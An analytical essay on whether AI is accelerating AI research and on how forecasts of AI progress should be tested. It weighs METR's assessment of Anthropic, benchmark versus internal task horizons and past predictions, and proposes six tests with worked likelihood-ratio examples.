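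METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI, which matches 80% of one doubling (2^0.8 = 1.74). METR also reported that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

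Another Anthropic measure, the share of its research and development that AI performs, gives a rough check on the figure of 1.7. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. If that 26% took people no time and everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1/0.74, or 1.35. To reach 1.7, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about a quarter faster with AI's help. That is plausible, and Claude's share had probably risen further by October.

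The public can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no bottleneck or steeply diminishing return that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers can't verify this from the published report.

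Bot Mutiny gives other reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Still, METR did get Anthropic's private figures, and the company's public statements look cautious beside them. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

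The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that could plausibly be due to AI's contribution to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. The evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is fairly strong, but the 80% figure, on which the cumulative view most depends, is an informed guess.

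### Benchmark horizons and internal tasks

METR found that the best public models complete 27-hour tasks half the time, but OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. For the internal horizon, he uses data on how AI performs at OpenAI and at Google, which released some with its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the benchmark horizon, he converts models' ECI scores into METR time horizons. Then he divides the benchmark horizon by the internal one:

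| Horizon at 80% success | Divided by OpenAI's internal horizon | Divided by Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark horizon of the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Horizon in the AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

*AI 2027* is a well-known forecast in which AI takes over its own development. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If those figures also apply to the top row, the matching models have benchmark horizons of a little over six hours.

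OpenAI's published success rates are roughly consistent with this. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges), crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute estimate is crude, because the curve is based on only two points and the tasks behind them are far longer, but it is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

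The benchmark figures are less reliable. Naam's 26.7 hours at 80% success is almost the same as the 27 hours that METR measured in November at 50% success. Given the past gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons, the 80% horizon of those public models is probably between two and nine hours. A good part of the ratios of 133 and 177 may therefore come from converting one index into another rather than from a difference between benchmarks and real work.

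The choice of index, the first of three criticisms Naam discusses in an addendum, affects every ratio based on an ECI score, including 33 and 41. With a benchmark horizon of two and a half hours, OpenAI's ratio would be about 12, which is still a big gap.

Some critics suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could partly explain the ratios that use the best models of any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with its own internal results. We don't know whether Anthropic's agents do better on its own research tasks, because, as Naam complains, Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

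The criticism about impossible tasks is more serious for an 80% horizon. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't in the code or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 57.5% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and about 44% of the longer ones. The same curve would then put their 80% horizon at 44 minutes, nearly three times as long as before. That would narrow the gap considerably but not close it.

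The two kinds of horizon may also measure task length differently. METR uses the time a newcomer to the project would need. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, an internal "one-hour task" may be a four-hour task on METR's scale. Researchers may also step in when an agent would have succeeded without them, and the November figures count those tasks as failures.

Together, these corrections could plausibly shrink a ratio of 33 to below ten. Benchmarks would still overstate performance on real research tasks severalfold, as one would expect on the narrow view, because the tests are made up of checkable tasks.

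Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on the success rate. For March, the curve through OpenAI's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so that horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would suggest. Agents at OpenAI seem to be taking on much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, though two points per curve are too few to be confident.

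### Other reasons for faster progress

More computing power might instead explain Anthropic's acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it. But experiments also need computing power. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, and OpenAI notes that its available computing power grew significantly over the same period.

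Changes in training can also speed up progress for a while, even when AI contributes nothing to the research. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, attributes the faster growth of time horizons to rapid growth in companies' spending on reinforcement learning. It expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that spending is a sizeable share of the total and can no longer grow so fast. A company can also fall behind in pretraining and then catch up with one unusually large model. Its scores would jump, and a fitted trend line would show acceleration until the next few models came out. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the speedup in late 2025, which makes its claim about the months since then more credible.

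Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the faster pace has to raise their estimate of at least one link. If AI did not add much labour, the same research effort must have produced more capability than expected. The accounting is right, but a gain from a new training method may not recur, so it shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of *r* by much.

"Twice as fast" means twice as many index points per year, and Lewis's objection that equal steps on the ECI need not be equal gains also applies to Anthropic's version. METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models have fewer questions left to get right. This makes the newest scores less exact.

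Davidson takes the speedup as evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, according to which extra labour without extra chips would achieve very little. The weak-link formula is a reason for some caution. With labour and computing power as equally weighted inputs and an elasticity of 0.5, raising research effort to 1.7 times its former level takes between five and six times the labour, and no amount of labour could raise it above twice its former level. A company close to that limit would look very successful until progress stopped accelerating. Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and that companies may find some better algorithms only by training at larger scales.

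An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and within a week the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

Overall, Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. In a later version, Davidson adds that the speedup might come mainly from help with coding, in which case it could level off once coding takes up little of researchers' time. Even without continuing acceleration, Davidson expects full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster.

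### Why faster research need not mean broader AI

Both the ECI and METR's assessment mostly concern tasks with clear answers, and METR considers the connection to broader real-world ability uncertain. A company could double its pace of improvement on those tasks without improving any faster at anything else.

Whether faster AI research improves AI broadly or only in some fields depends largely on what the research produces. A more efficient way to pretrain models helps with every subject in the training text, but a new practice environment for programming tasks helps mainly with programming, unless the skill transfers. Agents can build practice environments for law or sales too, but they can't speed up the clients and courts that would show whether the practice was realistic. If AI cut the time needed to develop a new training method from six months to three, while the results of a legal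 strategy still took a year to come in, programming skills would improve four times a year and legal strategy once. Both would get better, but the system's abilities would become more uneven.

AI research also requires judgment, above all in choosing what to investigate. OpenAI expects the least automatable work to become the bottleneck, and this choice could be that bottleneck as long as people make it. If agents begin to choose well, they will have learned a kind of judgment that is hard to check, which would be evidence of breadth as well as speed. Codex's part in the pretraining ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore matter more to the cumulative view than the number of hours its copies run.

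## Forecasts so far, and findings that would refute each view

Almost no result can refute either view if its supporters word it loosely. Supporters of the cumulative view can say after every missed date that general superiority will still come eventually, and after AI masters a skill, those who hold the narrow view can decide that it never needed general intelligence.

It is fair to revise the definition of "general" after seeing AI's results if the new definition also leads to testable predictions. No result could refute a definition that only ever excludes whatever AI has just learned to do. Kruer discounts AI's mathematical results because a theorem's statement already serves as an exact specification. This implies that models should keep doing worse on tasks for which nobody has written one, and future results could prove that wrong.

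Optimists can also change the definition of AGI. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) expected people to weaken the definition, or base it on income, so that they could announce AGI's arrival.

A fair test therefore needs a date, a measure and a threshold, all fixed before anyone knows the result. Marcus supplied all three when he predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, a list of challenges for AI, by the end of 2025. Anthropic's official forecast is much less precise. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This leaves unclear how to compare a model with a laureate in biology, or how many disciplines count as "most". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting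 AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn the forecast into something people can check.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions of an essay that forecast AGI by 2027 and states in advance what evidence would reverse each grade.

### Forecasts of speed

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours and a 20% chance of exceeding 40. The longest at the time was about five hours. Within seven weeks, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

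In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Cotra's earlier forecast was almost exactly right, and the forecast that replaced it looks nearly four times too high.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the revised guess was about tasks like those in METR's older collection, and the new tasks are harder. Horizons in hours are also imprecise. If METR's figure is off by up to a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler found possible, the real horizon is between 12 and 62 hours. That range is still below 100 hours, but it is wider than Cotra's original 15 to 40.

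Cotra had changed the forecast largely because of one model, Opus 4.6, whose time horizon had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the model's 80% horizon was close to the existing trend, and suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure. The article's own forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 has done worse so far.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expected slower growth. GPT-5 was a smaller advance than Greenblatt had thought possible. Afterward, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15% and forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes would have grown to between 15 and 16 hours by late November 2026,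 a little over half of what METR found.

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because its authors, at the AI Futures Project, attached numbers and dates to much of the story. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, AI Futures Project raised this to between 70% and 90%. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds figures for revenue and for the 80% time horizon. Together they show how uneven the record is:

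| Measure | *AI 2027* or its model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Coding horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | Passed three hours in April |
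| AI makes AI progress 1.7 times faster | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2026 |

The time horizon is the furthest behind. If the best public models now have an 80% horizon of three to nine hours, and that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, they will need another 13 to 19 months to reach three 40-hour weeks. Yet the research speed-up came early. In the scenario, agents were working alone for weeks by the time AI made research this much faster. Anthropic seems to have reached the same speed-up with much shorter horizons, unless its internal models are far ahead of the public ones.

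Other forecasters were also too optimistic about some benchmarks and too pessimistic about AI companies' sales. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, while sales were about twice what respondents predicted, according to AI Futures Project. In 2026, forecasters mostly underestimated benchmark scores. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score reached 94% in September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most.

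The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a long way in both directions. They became later during 2025, and then its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast for the "automated coder" earlier. This is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely in 2027.

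Nearly all these errors are about the speed of progress. A horizon of either 27 or 100 hours on software tasks is compatible with both views.

### Forecasts of breadth

The largest errors in forecasting AI's breadth were in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, which was verified in Lean, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Cotra's January list gave about an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year. Todd had given a 7% chance to a Millennium-type result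 by the end of 2027.

Todd's explanation matters more than the number because it shows that the mistake was about how far a skill would extend, as well as how soon. Todd suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The mistake counts against strong versions of the narrow view, in which models can only rearrange what they have seen. It counts much less against the version based on checkable tasks, because a new proof is as checkable as an old one.

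In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he described them as an alien tool that was "rocking the profession", according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). Critics had argued that useful agents would first need a breakthrough, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Wiblin saw no progress on any of these requirements, and thinks more training made errors at each step rare enough for agents to be useful. This is evidence that agents can be useful for programming without such a breakthrough, though other jobs may still require one.

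Marcus's formal predictions did better. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, including the one about the Marcus–Brundage tasks. He graded them himself, and some, such as the prediction that agents would be unreliable, had no threshold. The most famous prediction, that AGI would not arrive in 2025, is also weak evidence for the narrow view, because *AI 2027* didn't forecast it for that year either. Marcus has since predicted that there will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, which is a harder test.

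Several optimists made forecasts for 2025. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three that missed: Elon Musk's that AI would become smarter than people, Sam Altman of OpenAI's on fully autonomous AI workers, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic's that AI would write 90% of all code. Amodei's looks like an error of timing, since Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026. Musk's and Altman's were about broad ability, but a missed date alone can't show whether a forecast was wrong or only too early.

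Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes between six and 18 months, which would make the difference testable. Musk's forecast, made in April 2024, was for 20 months later. Tripling that gives a deadline of April 2029, after which the forecast should no longer be defended by saying it will eventually come true.

Lifland and colleagues make the boldest current forecast of breadth, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reach it partly by treating this as the next milestone after a superhuman AI researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people disagree about whether the first milestone leads to the second. The need to collect data in other fields could hold AI back however good it becomes at AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic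 provide no evidence about that. The objection seems right. If the superhuman researcher arrives on schedule, the length of time that experts in other fields keep their lead will be much better evidence about breadth than the researcher's arrival date.

### Six tests

The tests below have a deadline of the end of 2028. If present trends continue, models would match experts at rating arguments in the first half of that year, so the deadline allows for some delay. The table cites a source for each threshold or criterion that has one. The other thresholds are proposals, and adjusting them somewhat would be reasonable, but only before the results come in.

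| Test and present position | Cumulative view | Narrow view | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment tasks against checkable tasks; METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful | AI matches experts at judgment about two years after comparable checkable tasks, as Todd estimates. Against it: three generations of models in a row stay equally far below the experts | Scores level off below the experts. Against it: AI equals outside experts, under blind marking, in four of five unrelated fields | Noisy expert marks can look like a ceiling; models may have practised similar tasks |
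| Horizons on real work against benchmark horizons; benchmarks are perhaps ten times longer at OpenAI | The gap closes. Against it: the gap doubles | The gap stays or grows. Against it: horizons on real work reach half the benchmark figure | People delegate harder work as they trust AI more; some real tasks are impossible |
| Transfer to untrained fields; in small models, mathematics practice gave 45% to 71% of the gain in conversation that chat practice did | Training in one field helps in most others. Against it: the gain elsewhere is under a tenth of that from direct training | Gains stay in closely related fields. Against it: the gain is at least half that from direct training in most of ten unrelated fields | Practice may only teach answer formats or bring out existing knowledge |
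| Reliability against accuracy; 27 hours at 50% success, a few hours at 80% | Both horizons grow together. Against it: the 50% horizon passes a month while the 80% horizon stays under a day | Agents are dependable only where a program can check them. Against it: 80% success at month-long tasks, the level Redwood Research uses, on work no program can check | Slips on trivial tasks lower the 80% figure; few people have completed such long tasks under timed conditions |
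| Research speed at fixed computing power; about twice the old pace at Anthropic, with more chips | Progress keeps accelerating without extra chips, which is Davidson's criterion. Against it: AI does nearly all the research work for a year and the pace doesn't rise | Any acceleration fades or is limited to checkable tasks. Against it: judgment also improves faster and faster at fixed computing power | Extra chips for experiments; one-off gains from new training methods; secret evidence |
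| Whole jobs without supervision; 41% of freelance projects, all with complete briefs | Other desk jobs soon follow AI research. Against it: AI replaces the best human researchers, by Lifland and colleagues' definition, but a year later most other desk jobs still need people to correct it daily | People stay necessary in most jobs. Against it: AI does ten of 20 randomly chosen desk jobs alone for six months, as well as the people who held them | Hidden human help flatters AI; laws and customers' habits hold it back |

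Only the transfer test directly tests the mechanism, because AI could pass the tests of judgment, reliability and whole jobs through separate training in each field. But outsiders can't run the transfer test on leading models.

Tests of judgment are scarce too. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often examines claims about AI, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed. To run the test in the table, METR or a similar organization would have to give outside experts the same instructions as the models and not tell the markers which designs came from the experts and which from the models.

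The research test works only if a company holds its computing power steady or keeps records good enough to separate the effect of computing power from that of AI labour. Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have established the cause.

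The step up to month-long tasks may also be smaller than it seems. Cotra points out that a month-long software project often goes faster when a team shares it. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. A long project that agents complete this way should still count in the table, provided no person split it up for them.

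Simulations are a poor substitute for real customers when testing whether AI can do a whole job. Wiblin describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In July 2026 AI was still struggling to run a business. Trials like these are small and odd, but they include parts of a job that freelance benchmarks leave out.

### How far one result should move someone

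Refutation is rarely complete, so it helps to calculate how much a result should change someone's mind. The rule is

new odds = old odds × P(result if the cumulative view is true) / P(result if the narrow view is true).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. For example, someone might start with even odds between the two views. They might also think that AI has a 60% chance of equaling outside experts at judgment in four of five fields at the end of 2028, under the conditions in the table, if the cumulative view is right, and a 15% chance if the narrow view is right. If AI does equal the experts, the ratio is 0.60/0.15, or 4, so the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1 and the person's confidence in the cumulative view rises from 50% to 80%.

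If AI fails the test, the ratio is 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, and confidence falls to 32%. Failure changes this person's confidence less than success would, because failure had a 40% chance even under the cumulative view.

Developers may have trained their models on very similar tasks, which would make the test less informative. If there is a 20% chance of this, and AI would then pass 90% of the time whichever view is true, the chance of passing becomes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%, or 66%, on the cumulative view, and 30% on the narrow view. The ratio between these chances drops from 4 to 2.2, and a pass raises confidence in the cumulative view only to 69%. Keeping the tasks secret would therefore make a pass much stronger evidence.

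A surprising result can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 if it is about equally surprising under both views. The most aggressive model that Lifland and colleagues used gave less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as it apparently had by November. But faster progress on checkable research tasks is also compatible with the narrow view. If the result had a 4% chance under the cumulative view and a 3% chance under the narrow view, the ratio would be 1.33. Someone who started at even odds should then raise their probability for the cumulative view only to 57%, while bringing their expected dates for AI research forward by much more.

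The calculation also assumes that one of the two views is true. A third possibility is that developers make AI broadly capable one field at a time, with little transfer between fields. If each possibility starts at one third, and separate training makes a pass on the judgment test as likely as the cumulative view does, at 60%, then a pass lowers the narrow view to 11% and raises the other two to 44% each. Distinguishing between those two would require the transfer test.
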